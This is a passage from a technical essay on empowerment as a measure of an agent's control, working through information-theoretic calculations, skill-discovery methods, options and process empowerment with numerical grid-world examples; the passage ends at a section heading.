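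The method of Salge and colleagues is much faster. Calculating values across all the pendulum's states took days with the sampling methods for more than two time steps, and less than a second with theirs. It treats the world as linear near the current state:

S = TA + Z,

where A is the list of continuous actions, S is the resulting state, Z is the noise and the matrix T gives the effect of each action on each state variable. A standard decomposition of T turns this into several independent Gaussian channels, and their capacities add up:

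C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P.

Here gᵢ is the strength of channel i, and Pᵢ is its share of the total power P, which limits how large the actions can be. The best allocation gives power to the strongest channel first, and to the next one when that would add more capacity.

The noise does not appear in this formula because the method sets its variance to 1. This loses nothing if the modeller knows the real noise, since dividing each state variable by its own noise level leaves the mutual information unchanged. The pendulum experiments, however, had no real noise to divide by. With the angle in radians, a variance of 1 means a typical error of about 57 degrees, which helps to explain why the values in one of the maps only run from 0.20 to 0.33 bits.

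Changing the power P or the noise can also reverse the ranking of two states. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so dividing the noise variance by ten has the same effect as multiplying P by ten. The table compares one person who has strong control over one direction, as in a corridor, with another who has weaker control over two directions, as in a room.

| Ratio of power to noise | One direction, g = 4 (bits) | Two directions, g = 2 each (bits) |
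|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 3.46 |

The corridor scores higher than the room when the noise is large, but lower when it is small. Salge and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the pendulum. With time steps of 0.7 seconds, raising P created a new region of high empowerment around the hanging position, and the pendulum then stayed there instead of swinging up. They suspect that this reflects a real change, because it happens at roughly the point where the motor becomes strong enough to lift the pendulum directly. That may be right, but in the formula, strengthening the motor has the same effect as assuming less noise.

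Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, later trained neural networks to estimate the matrix from recorded behaviour, including camera images. Their method still assumes Gaussian noise, now in coordinates the networks learn.

### Many bits in a small space

A modeller could set the smallest difference that counts by measuring the real noise in a person's movements, but this would include many differences that don't matter to her. A person with steady hands can place a cup to within a few millimetres of where she intends, and nearly all the positions she can choose between are equally good to her. Ji and colleagues examine when such fine control helps an agent with a task it doesn't yet know.

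Their agent has a set of skills, which are closed-loop behaviours that it selects by a label. After it has learned them, it finds out how much reward each state gives and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The average reward it gets this way, over all the reward functions it might face, measures how well it can adapt. For a world with separate states, they draw each state's reward independently from a bell curve with mean zero. They prove that

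J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where J is the average reward from the best skill and I is the mutual information between skill and outcome, in natural units. Each bit therefore guarantees a reward of at least about 0.34. An agent with no choice of skill would average zero.

The proof has two steps. First, the best skill does at least as well as any one skill and as the average of all the skills, so J must be large if the skills' outcome probabilities differ a lot from their average. Second, those probabilities must differ a lot from their average if the outcome reveals much about the skill.

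The guarantee can be weak. If each of the 100 squares in the house is a state, the standard version of the theorem gives each square's reward a standard deviation of 10. A person who can walk to any square picks the best of the 100 rewards, so her reward averages 25.1. The theorem guarantees an average of only 2.28 for her 6.64 bits of empowerment.

More empowerment doesn't always mean better adaptation, even when states are discrete. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two targets for certain with one that can aim at any of three but hits the chosen target only 23 times in 30. The first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0.57, yet the second adapts better, with an average reward of 0.95 against 0.80. This reversal depends on their scaling, which spreads rewards more widely when there are more targets. With the same spread, the second agent would average 0.55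 and the first 0.56. But if the second agent hit its target 80% of the time, it would average 0.59 with 0.66 bits, so the less empowered agent can adapt better even without the scaling.

In continuous worlds the link can fail completely. For example, an agent might have K skills, each of which takes it in one step to its own target, where it stays. If we observe the agent at a random time, it is still at the start with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise, its state identifies the skill exactly, so the mutual information is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases.

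All K targets are then placed inside a ball of radius ε. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With distance in metres, γ = 0.95 and a million targets inside a ball of radius one millimetre, the agent has 18.9 bits, but its choice of skill changes the expected reward by at most 0.0019. In the house with 100 squares, the agent has only 6.3 bits, calculated the same way, but the expected rewards of skills that target rooms 8 metres apart can differ by up to 7.6.

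The two results differ mainly in what they assume about rewards. The first assumes that neighbouring states have unrelated rewards, so a difference of one millimetre can matter as much as one of ten metres. The second assumes that close outcomes have similar rewards. The ball can hold a finite number of targets, so a very fine grid has the same problem as a continuous space. Neither assumption fits everything a person does. The second roughly fits the position of a cup on a table, but not the width of a key, which won't open the door if it is one millimetre too wide.

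Ji and colleagues also prove that adaptation can be zero when rewards vary only in ways that the skills don't affect. For example, the dial with 1,000 settings doesn't help a person who only wants to get out of a locked room.

### Measures that take distance into account

The ball is possible because mutual information depends on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on how far apart they are. Stretching or shrinking a whole world, together with its noise, therefore leaves the value unchanged.

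This affects robots that learn skills by making each skill identifiable from the robot's final state. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with several such methods. With most of them, the robot learned to hold different poses in place, because small differences in its joints were enough to identify the skill. With two of the methods, the robot's state changed less between start and finish than when it acted at random.

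Their alternative, LSD, rewards the robot for travelling. Each skill is a direction z on a learned map φ, and the method maximises the average of

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y,

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The first part rewards movement across the map in the chosen direction. The constraint prevents the map from exaggerating distances, so the robot can only score highly by making a large change in its actual state. It learned to travel far in almost every direction, and it covered more ground than with any of the other methods.

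The drawback is that someone has to choose how to measure distance. LSD uses straight-line distance between lists of state variables, after scaling each variable by how much it varies when the robot acts at random. The learned map then had almost no correlation with the angles of the robot's leg joints. Largely ignoring joint angles suits a walking robot, but it would be a poor way to describe a pianist's control. Straight-line distance also means little between two camera images, as the LSD paper acknowledges. According to *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) criticises straight-line distance for favouring easy changes, such as moving a robot's own arm instead of the object in front of it. The 2023 method therefore learns a distance that is larger for harder changes, while the language-guided method uses differences in meaning.

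*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure. Both measures compare how skills and states occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated. The Wasserstein measure counts how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it grows as the outcomes move apart. METRA measures distance as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, which is the same whether states are described by coordinates or by images. It was the first method of its kind to learn varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots using only images as input.

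It is unclear whether METRA succeeded because it abandoned mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that the mutual-information framework can explain METRA's success, and presents a method based on mutual information that performs equally well.

The METRA paper notes that the choice of distance determines which behaviours an agent learns first when it can learn only a limited number. Travel time is a sensible distance for a robot learning to walk, but a poor guide to what matters to a person. Two equally comfortable park benches may be hundreds of steps apart, while the two positions of a switch that calls an ambulance are one step apart.

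## How the list of available actions changes the value

The modeller also lists the agent's available actions, and can describe the same abilities in a short list or a long one. For example, "step north" can be one entry or two, one for each leading foot. Listing an ability twice doesn't change empowerment, and adding an entry never lowers it. The increase from a new entry depends on what was already on the list and on whether the agent can use the new ability at the same time as the old ones.

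### Duplicates and new entries

Adding an action cannot lower empowerment, because the agent can give the new action a probability of zero. It follows that removing an action cannot raise empowerment. If two actions have the same outcome probabilities, removing one of them leaves empowerment unchanged. The agent can pick the remaining action whenever it would have picked the other, and each outcome then occurs as often as before. Knowing the action also leaves the same uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information and its maximum stay the same. Renaming actions has no effect either, because the formula contains only probabilities.

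Some new actions add nothing even though no existing action has the same effect. "Toss a coin, then step north or south" is one, because a person who chooses between north and south herself gets the same outcomes equally often and leaves nothing to the coin. There is an exact test for such cases. Let C be the empowerment with the existing list, and p*(s) the probability of each outcome under the best mix of existing actions. The new action a raises empowerment only if

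Σ p(s|a) log₂ (p(s|a) / p*(s)) > C.

The left side, which the Blahut–Arimoto procedure also uses, measures how much the action's outcomes differ from the average outcome. An action that can lead to a new state always meets the condition, because p*(s) is zero for that state, which makes the sum infinite.

For example, the faulty lamp panel, which lights the wrong lamp one time in four, gives 0.19 bits. An engineer adds a third button that always lights the red lamp. When used optimally, the old buttons light each lamp half the time, so the new button scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit on the test and passes easily. Empowerment rises to 0.56 bits. The old red button is now redundant, because pressing the new button two times in three and the green button one time in three has the same effect.

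### Joining two lists

Let C₁ and C₂ be a person's empowerment in the same state with each of two lists of actions. If she has both lists, she uses the first with some probability λ. Even an observer who could see which list she used would learn at most h(λ) bits from that, where h(λ) is the uncertainty about which list it is. The outcome then adds at most C₁ or C₂:

I(A; S′) ≤ h(λ) + λC₁ + (1 − λ)C₂.

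The right side is largest when λ = 2^C₁ / (2^C₁ + 2^C₂). Her empowerment C with both lists therefore satisfies

max(C₁, C₂) ≤ C ≤ log₂ (2^C₁ + 2^C₂).

Since 2^C is the equivalent number of alternatives, the upper bound means that joining two lists gives at most the sum of their equivalent alternatives. It gives the full sum when no outcome of one list can also result from the other. If the actions on one list take her to each floor by lift, those on the other take her to the same floors by the stairs, and only the floor counts, joining the lists adds nothing.

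A single action on its own has a capacity of zero, so adding one action to a list with a capacity of C bits raises the capacity by at most log₂ (1 + 2^−C) bits. This limit is 1 bit for an agent that had no choice before, but only 0.087 bits for an agent that already had 4 bits.

By contrast, a torch that the person can switch on or off alongside her other actions adds 1 bit wherever she is. The dial she carried also added the same amount everywhere. In general, the capacities of two controls add up if each control affects only its own part of the outcome, any noise in the two parts is independent, and the model records both parts.

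| Empowerment before (bits) | Equivalent alternatives | Most that one extra action can add (bits) | Added by an independent on/off switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.585 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.322 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.087 | 1 |
| 6.64 | 100 | 0.014 | 1 |

The last row describes the person in the house of 100 squares. Adding a front door, with the street counted as one more state, raises her empowerment by 0.014 bits, while adding the torch raises it by 1 bit. The door would add the same 0.014 bits if it led to a cupboard, or if the house were on fire and she needed to get out.

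The modeller partly decides whether the torch is an independent control or another action. On an open grid with a horizon of one step, a person who can stand still or step in four directions has five outcomes. If switching the torch uses her one step, she has six outcomes and gains 0.26 bits. If she can switch it while walking, she has ten and gains 1 bit. The difference between the two cases shrinks as the horizon grows. With five steps, the torch adds 0.74 bits if switching it uses a step and 1 bit if it doesn't.

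As the pushable box showed, a new ability affects empowerment only through the outcomes that the model records. Klyubin and colleagues also tried a box that the agent could not push. Empowerment fell near this box because it blocked the agent's movement, and sensing the box made no difference. An agent that could push the box avoided this loss, even if it sensed only its own position.

The limit on how much one extra action can add to empowerment applies to a single entry on the list. When the horizon is longer than one step, each entry is a whole sequence of actions, so a new primitive action adds many entries at once. An agent that can only step north, south, east or west has 64 three-step sequences, which lead to 16 squares of an open grid, so its empowerment is 4 bits. Adding "stand still" gives it 125 sequences and 25 squares, or 4.64 bits. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard,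 every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so without standing still, the number of steps fixes the colour on which it finishes. Standing still lets it finish on either colour, which over long horizons nearly doubles the number of squares it can reach and adds almost one bit.

### One hundred actions, two results

As with the agent in the corner of a grid, duplicate actions do matter if a modeller skips the maximisation and assumes that the agent picks every action equally often. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two states. If it picks every action equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because it ends up in the same state 99 times out of 100.

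A modeller who listed the 99 equivalent actions as one would get 1 bit by either method. With nine equivalent actions instead of 99, uniform choice gives 0.47 bits, and with 999 it gives 0.01, although the agent can choose between the same two results in every case. An agent that actually chooses uniformly at random from the list of 100 has an effective empowerment of 0.08 bits.

Longer horizons create such duplicates even if the modeller adds none. In another example from the same paper, an agent starts in a state where its two actions have different results. One of the world's three states is a dead end that the agent can never leave. At a horizon of five steps, there are 32 action sequences, and many finish in the dead end. Under uniform choice, the equivalent number of alternatives falls from 2 at one step to 1.75 at two steps and 1.14 at five, while the maximised value stays at 2.

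Duplicates also matter when designers reward an agent for behaving unpredictably, which is a common way to make it explore. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the variety of an agent's actions from the variety of the states that follow. If each of the 100 actions is equally likely, the variety of actions is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the variety of next states is 0.08 bits. The usual bonus for an action with probability π is −log π. For deterministic worlds, the paper replaces π with the total probability of all actions with the same result. This lowers the bonus for each of the 99 equivalent actions from 6.64 bits to 0.014 bits, while the bonus for the remaining action stays at 6.64 bits.

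### Keeping only a few sequences

Ordinary empowerment lets the agent use any sequence on the list, however long the list is. In *Impoverished Empowerment* (2009), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv considered this implausible for an animal because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Their agent examines every short sequence in a "working" memory but keeps only a fixed number in a "long-term" memory. It can step in four directions on a grid with walls and senses only its position.

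The method starts by calculating empowerment in the usual way, which gives the best probability for each sequence. It then sorts the sequences into as many groups as the agent may keep, using the information bottleneck, a technique that Tishby and colleagues published in 1999 for compressing one variable while preserving what it reveals about another. Here it looks for groups G that make

I(G; A) − β I(G; S)

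as small as possible, where A is the sequence, S is the final state and β sets how much weight to give to preserving information. Sequences that lead to the same state reveal the same thing about the outcome, so they fall into the same group. Finally, the method keeps one sequence from each group, favouring the one that contributes most to empowerment.

With three steps, the agent has 64 action sequences and can reach 16 states. If it may keep only 16 sequences, it keeps one for each state and its empowerment stays at 4 bits, so the other 48 were redundant. If it may keep only 12, it can reach only 12 states, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits.

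The four states the agent gives up are the ones that the most sequences reach. On an open grid, these would be the four squares next to the start. Nine sequences lead to each of them, compared with three for each of the eight squares a knight's move away and one for each of the four squares three steps away in a straight line.

*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017, doctoral thesis) explains why. Each reachable state contributes equally to empowerment, and the action sequences that lead to it share that contribution. With 16 reachable states and 4 bits of empowerment, each state contributes 0.25 bits. If only one sequence leads to a state, it gets all 0.25 bits, but if nine do, each gets 0.028 bits. So when two states have to share a group, the sequence that represents the group usually leads to the state that is harder to reach.

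But this preference does not increase the agent's empowerment after the cut. Any 12 different states give 3.58 bits, including a set that keeps all four of the nearest squares. The preference comes from scoring each sequence against the full list, which contains many routes to near squares, even though the agent will keep at most one route to each square.

A tighter limit makes the effect stronger. There are 4,096 six-step sequences, and the agent could keep four. In the typical results that Anthony and his co-authors show, each of the four led to a place that no other sequence reached. On an open grid, 400 of the 4,096 sequences return to the starting square, but only one goes six squares due north. The method would keep the sequence that goes north and drop all 400 that return to the start. The thesis describes this as a shortcoming, because losing central states narrows the range of strategies.

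### Noise and longer sequences

The surviving sequences can also be too similar. In one test, the agent started near doorways to four rooms and could keep four sequences of four steps. The method did not favour the choice a human observer might expect, one sequence for each room, because it counts two neighbouring squares as no less distinct than two squares in different rooms.

The researchers then gave each step a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the agent's choices spread out into different rooms. Noise can move an agent to a square next to its target, so sequences with neighbouring targets become easy to confuse. If an observer mistook each of two targets for the other 5% of the time, the choice between them would carry 0.71 bits instead of 1. Targets in different rooms avoid most of this loss. The noise therefore lowers the agent's total control, but it also makes the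 method favour sequences that end in clearly different places.

Some of the chosen sequences also included a deliberate push against a door frame. A random step replaces the intended one 5% of the time, but one time in four the replacement is the same step, so a step normally goes wrong 3.75% of the time. In a doorway, pushing against either side of the frame has the same result, so a push goes wrong only 2.5% of the time. Anthony describes the pushing as completely unanticipated.

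The same method can build longer sequences in stages. For a horizon of 15 steps, the agent examines all 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences and keeps 16. It extends each of these by every possible five steps, keeps 16 of the resulting 16,384 sequences, and repeats this step once. In total it examines 1,024 + 16,384 + 16,384 = 33,792 sequences, instead of all 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion. The final 16 sequences reached the far points in all four compass directions and more than half of the far corners, but several ended close together because sequences that started differently later converged.

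This large reduction in computation can lower the measured empowerment. On an open grid, 15 steps can lead to 256 squares, or 8 bits, but 16 sequences can carry at most 4 bits. The agent can keep all 8 bits and most of the reduction by building sequences one step at a time and keeping one for each state it can reach. It then examines only 4,960 sequences over the 15 steps. This works in a deterministic world because what the agent can do next depends only on where it is. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2014) uses this method for its later calculations. In one of its puzzles, 268 million sequences of 14 steps lead to just 229 states.

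A fixed limit can also hide differences between situations. If the person in the house may keep only 16 sequences, her empowerment is 4 bits whether she is locked in a room of 25 squares or can reach all 100. Unlocking the door now adds nothing, although it added 2 bits without the limit. Anthony and his co-authors did not use the limited version to score states, and said they had given up that use in order to find useful patterns of action.

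### Grouping sequences by what they lead to

The 2014 paper also changes how the agent chooses which action sequences to keep. The original grouping is arbitrary when there are fewer groups than reachable states, because nothing in the calculation relates one state to another. The new version calculates where the agent might be some steps after each initial sequence, treating every continuation as equally likely, and groups the initial sequences whose possible futures overlap. From each group, it keeps the sequence expected to leave the agent with the most empowerment. On a grid, this groups neighbouring squares together and removes the preference for places with only one route.

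Anthony and colleagues tested this in a puzzle where a box blocked a doorway and the agent could keep two of its 256 four-step sequences. When the method evaluated three steps beyond these sequences, about half of the results cleared the doorway by pushing the box to one side, and nearly all the others pushed the box into the doorway. When it evaluated five steps beyond, 93% of the results left the box where it was, with the agent standing beside it. From there, the agent could still push the box either way, and its empowerment was 5.25 bits, compared with 4.95 bits after clearing the doorway.

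Looking two steps further ahead thus changed which options the agent kept, although its abilities and the puzzle were the same. The modeller also chooses the number of groups, and the paper suggests that there is rarely a "correct" number. If the agent is a person, evidence about how many alternatives people can handle could help the modeller choose. Every sequence on these lists is also fixed in advance, so none can include a conditional instruction such as "if the door is locked, try the window".

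## Options: actions that last several steps

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components: the states in which the agent can start it, a rule that gives the probability of each primitive action in each state, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an agent can start the option "open the door" only where there is a door. It then follows the rule to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. The rule and the stopping probability may also depend on everything that has happened since the option began, so the option can stop after a set time, even if the door is still closed. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so a modeller can put primitive actions and longer options on the same list.

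Replacing primitive actions with options can change how long a choice lasts, whether the agent responds to events on the way, and how many alternatives it has. All three affect measured empowerment and are easy to confuse. In the house of four rooms, someone in the middle of a room who chooses a single step has 0 bits of empowerment if the modeller records only which room she ends up in. If she chooses among four options that each take her to a different room, she has 2 bits. She would have the same 2 bits with single steps if she had enough time to take them, so the whole increase comes from the longer duration.

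Options can also reduce empowerment. If every option ends in the centre of a room, the agent can reach only four squares, so it has 2 bits of empowerment even if the modeller treats each square as a separate state. Single steps over the same time give it 6.64 bits.

### The limit on what options can add

If the duration and the recorded outcomes stay the same, no set of options can give more empowerment than the best closed-loop use of primitive actions:

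E_options(s, T) ≤ E_closed(s, T).

Here T is the number of primitive steps before the modeller reads the outcome. E_closed is the capacity over all ways of choosing primitive actions, including those that respond to events. E_options is the capacity over all ways of using a given set of options.

The inequality holds because an agent that follows options still takes one primitive action at each step. Sutton and colleagues point out that any rule for choosing options therefore determines a rule for choosing primitive actions, which they call a flat policy. The flat policy's next action may depend on past states as well as the current one, because it depends on which option is under way, but closed-loop behaviour allows this. Primitive actions can therefore produce any outcome probabilities that options can. Using options only shortens the list of available behaviours, which cannot increase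 the capacity.

Fixed action sequences are also a special case of closed-loop behaviour, so open-loop empowerment cannot exceed closed-loop empowerment either. Options can still exceed open-loop empowerment when the world is noisy, because they can respond to the noise. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal, and options cannot exceed them. So options can appear to raise empowerment only if they last longer, the modeller recorded different outcomes, the comparison is with fixed sequences, or the estimate for primitive actions is too low.

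A similar limit applies to rewards. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note that an agent can always achieve the best possible behaviour with primitive actions alone, while a fixed set of options may exclude it. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors might fail on a sticking door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Options do help the agent learn and plan faster, because it has fewer decisions to consider. An agent with options may therefore earn more reward in practice, even though the options cannot raise the maximum possible reward.

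Keeping the duration the same also requires care when the reading time is random. Suppose the modeller reads the outcome after each step with probability 0.05, so the reading comes after 20 steps on average. If the modeller applies the same probability after each four-step option, the average becomes 80 steps. Ji and colleagues apply the probability after each primitive step and show that all the outcome probabilities an agent can produce from a given starting state form a single convex set. Options can only select points within this set. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) introduces "discounted empowerment", which balances control over short and long horizons.

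### Four steps, four options or sixteen steps

The effect of duration is easiest to see in the open grid, because nothing there is random. With the same five actions as before, the person can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so four single steps let her reach 41 cells, an empowerment of 5.36 bits.

Now suppose she chooses among five options that each last four steps: walk four squares north, south, east or west, or stay put. Four choices still give her 41 possible end points, and so 5.36 bits. She can now finish up to 16 squares away instead of 4, but there are gaps between the end points. If she chose each of the 16 steps separately, she could reach all 545 squares in that area, for 9.09 bits.

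| What she chooses | Steps taken | Possible end cells | Bits | Bits per choice | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four single steps | 4 | 41 | 5.36 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Four options of four steps | 16 | 41 | 5.36 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| Sixteen single steps | 16 | 545 | 9.09 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The options give as many bits per choice as four single steps and far more than sixteen single steps, but they give the fewest bits per step. Only the last two rows have the same duration, and in that comparison her empowerment is 3.73 bits lower with the options.

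If each step takes half a second, the three rows give 2.68, 0.67 and 1.14 bits per second. Rates in bits per second can be used to compare models whose time steps differ in length, but only if the rates cover the same length of time. On an open grid, once the horizon is more than a few steps long, doubling the number of steps adds only about two bits, so a longer horizon raises the total but lowers the rate.

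The modeller can also mix the two kinds of action. Suppose each of the agent's four choices can be any of the five single-step actions or a walk of four squares in any of the four directions. The agent can then finish in any of 265 cells, which gives 8.05 bits of empowerment. This is 2.69 bits more than four single-step actions give, but the four choices can now last up to 16 steps. With 16 single-step actions, the agent would have 9.09 bits.

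The empowerment lost by using options depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the modeller merges the cells into four-by-four blocks and the person starts in the corner of a block. Four single steps can take her to any of six blocks, which gives 2.58 bits. The four options can take her to any of 41, which still gives 5.36 bits, and sixteen single steps to any of 45, which gives 5.49 bits. Merging the cells therefore reduces the loss from using options from 3.73 bits to 0.13. Long actions lose few of the outcomes the modeller counts, as long as the outcomes are about as coarse as the actions.

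### Reading the whole path

All these figures are based only on the cell where the person finishes. *The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) counts whole paths instead. On the open grid, four single steps and four options can each trace 5⁴ = 625 paths, which gives 9.29 bits. Sixteen single steps can trace 5¹⁶ paths, which gives 37.15 bits. A modeller could also record the person's position every four steps, which would give 21.43 bits for sixteen single steps and 9.29 bits for the four options.

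The limit on options holds within each of these readings but not across them. Four options scored on paths have 9.29 bits, slightly more than the 9.09 bits of sixteen single steps scored on end points. Someone who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the options had increased her control.

Binas and colleagues tested their version on an agent that pushes three overlapping patches around a small image. At each step, the agent applies a force to each of the image's 81 pixels, and a patch moves only if enough of the forces on it point the same way. The agent receives a random string of eight bits and has to act so that it can later work out the string from its memory of what it has seen. After training, it needed a median of 9 steps to do this, compared with 179 for a baseline that in effect guessed. In one run, all the patches were in the centre of the image at both steps 8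 and 16, but the agent had still sent information because it remembered the different paths that led there.

Path reading therefore suits an agent that keeps a record of what it did. It is a less natural measure of a person's control over her surroundings, because the route she takes to the kitchen, for example, usually leaves no trace once she is there.

### Variational Intrinsic Control and the "dangerous" grid

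Closed-loop empowerment in the form that most later work uses comes from Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. They replaced the fixed sequence in the definition with an option Ω and measured the information between the option and the state s_f in which it stops:

I(Ω; s_f | s₀).

The agent tries to increase this value by changing how often it picks each option and what the options do. The paper stresses that an option should count only if the agent can learn to carry it out, because a possible action is of no use to an agent that can't learn it.

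In their first method, the agent picks an option and follows it until it stops. A separate model then uses the agent's final location to estimate which option it followed. The agent's reward increases with the probability the model assigns to the correct option, so the agent learns to make its options end in different places. They tested this with 30 options on a grid where, after one step in five, the agent was pushed in a random direction. The agent still learned options that ended in separate parts of the grid.

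The number of options also limits measured empowerment. With thirty options, it can be at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits, however many places the agent could reach. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, criticises the method for this limit because a designer rarely knows the right number of options in advance.

Gregor and his co-authors designed a "dangerous" grid to show why options need to respond to events. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. The agent can safely move only left or right on cells of one colour, and only up or down on cells of the other. Any other action, including standing still, sends it to a corner at the end of the corridor, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it is.

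An agent that can see its cell always knows which moves are safe, but one following a fixed sequence doesn't know whether its last move worked, so it soon loses track of the colour it is standing on. Suppose one safe move in five fails. The best fixed sequences alternate between horizontal and vertical moves, so the first failure makes the next move unsafe. The chance of completing six moves without being sent to the corner is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and for sixteen moves it is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

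Gregor and colleagues calculated exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent guided by it would prefer the corridor. They compare following a fixed sequence to crossing a city with every step planned in advance, which would almost certainly get a person hit by a car. With closed-loop options, the agent learned to travel safely to different parts of the square.

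They also write that closed-loop empowerment grows "quadratically with the option length". They give no unit, but they can only mean the number of reachable states. Safe moves in the square alternate between horizontal and vertical, so if none fails, an even number n of moves can lead to (n/2 + 1)² cells. The number of cells therefore grows quadratically, from 9 after four moves to 81 after sixteen, while empowerment in bits only doubles, from 3.17 to 6.34. This reading also fits the rest of the paper, where they often convert results into approximate numbers of reachable states.

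### How much responding to events adds

The paper also compares open-loop and closed-loop options on ordinary grids, where the world pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. Both kinds of option have the same length, so the difference comes from the ability to respond to the pushes. The table gives some of the results, with the equivalents in bits in brackets.

| Grid | Steps | Reachable states, open-loop | Reachable states, closed-loop |
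|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 (1.89) | 12.6 (3.66) |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 (2.04) | 15.1 (3.92) |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 (1.72) | 19.0 (4.25) |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 (2.23) | 45.9 (5.52) |

On the open grid, the ability to respond adds much more control than extra time does. With ten steps, it adds 1.77 bits, while doubling the number of steps adds 0.26 bits to the closed-loop value and 0.15 to the open-loop value.

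On the largest grid without noise, the same method found about 403 states reachable in 25 steps, or 8.66 bits. Noise reduced this by 3.1 bits for an agent that could respond and by 6.4 bits for one that could not. These values come from trained agents, so they depend partly on how well each agent learned.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted an exact closed-loop value instead of a bound or an estimate. They consider every rule that chooses each action using all the states and actions so far. Process empowerment is the most information that this whole history can carry about the final state:

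E_process(s₀) = max I(S_T; S₁, …, S_T₋₁, A₀, …, A_T₋₁ | s₀),

where the maximum is over these rules. They extend the Blahut–Arimoto procedure to find it. The extended version keeps a separate rule for each time step and updates the rules in turn until the value stops changing.

The main test is a "windy bridge". A small area on the left leads to a three-step bridge over water, with a large open area on the other side. Wind sometimes replaces the agent's step with a random one, and an agent that falls into the water can do nothing more. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, because most fixed action sequences end in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the left and never reaches the open area. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so an agent that follows the same rule with this measure crosses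 it. Without wind, the two measures are equal.

In another test, a simple controller pushed an agent along a hallway towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, and empowerment determined some of the agent's moves. Without noise, both process and open-loop empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle. When 20% of moves were random, only process empowerment did. On a racetrack where the controller sometimes steered the agent off the road, process empowerment still worked with 25% noise, while open-loop empowerment almost completely failed.

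However, process empowerment can count the effects of chance as influence, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent observes the full state, the formula reduces to

H(S_T) − H(S_T | S_T₋₁, A_T₋₁).

The formula subtracts only the uncertainty that the last step adds. If a random event happens earlier and the agent observes it, the history includes that event, so the formula counts it as information about the final state.

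In the example of the two light switches with opposite wiring, suppose chance takes the person to one of them on her first step, and she sets it on her second. If she must choose her whole sequence of actions in advance, she has no control over the lamp, as when the modeller merged the two starting states. If she can see which switch she has reached before setting it, she can turn the lamp on or off as she chooses, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Process empowerment gives the same answer if the final reading records only the lamp, but not if it records the switch as well.

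| Final reading | Open-loop (bits) | Closed-loop (bits) | Process empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp and switch | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The extra bit in the last column identifies the switch, which was chosen at random. Process empowerment is never lower than closed-loop empowerment, because the agent's choice of behaviour affects the final state only through the history. The history therefore contains at least as much information about that state as the choice does.

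On the windy bridge, process empowerment is therefore higher than open-loop empowerment partly because the agent can respond to intermediate states and partly because the formula counts some noise as influence. The experiments don't separate these two effects. Responding certainly helps, since an agent that can correct its course is less likely to end up in the water, but the gap may exaggerate how much. Tiomkin and his co-authors suggest removing the intermediate states from the part of the formula that measures influence, while still letting the agent respond to them, but they don't yet have a similar procedure for calculating that version.

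The second method in *Variational Intrinsic Control* has a related problem because it treats the agent's whole path as the option. Kwon splits the information between the path and the final state into a part from the actions and a part from the world's random transitions. The original reward includes only the part from the actions, and Kwon shows that this biases the reward in noisy worlds and can lead to worse training. Kwon's correction adds the missing part, which recovers the mutual information as defined for paths. But if the final reading records both the lamp and the switch, the person gets 1 bit under the original reward and 2 under the corrected one, and the extra bit again comes from the randomly chosen switch. The open-loop and closed-loop figures for noisy grids came from this second method with its original reward.

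### Hierarchical Empowerment

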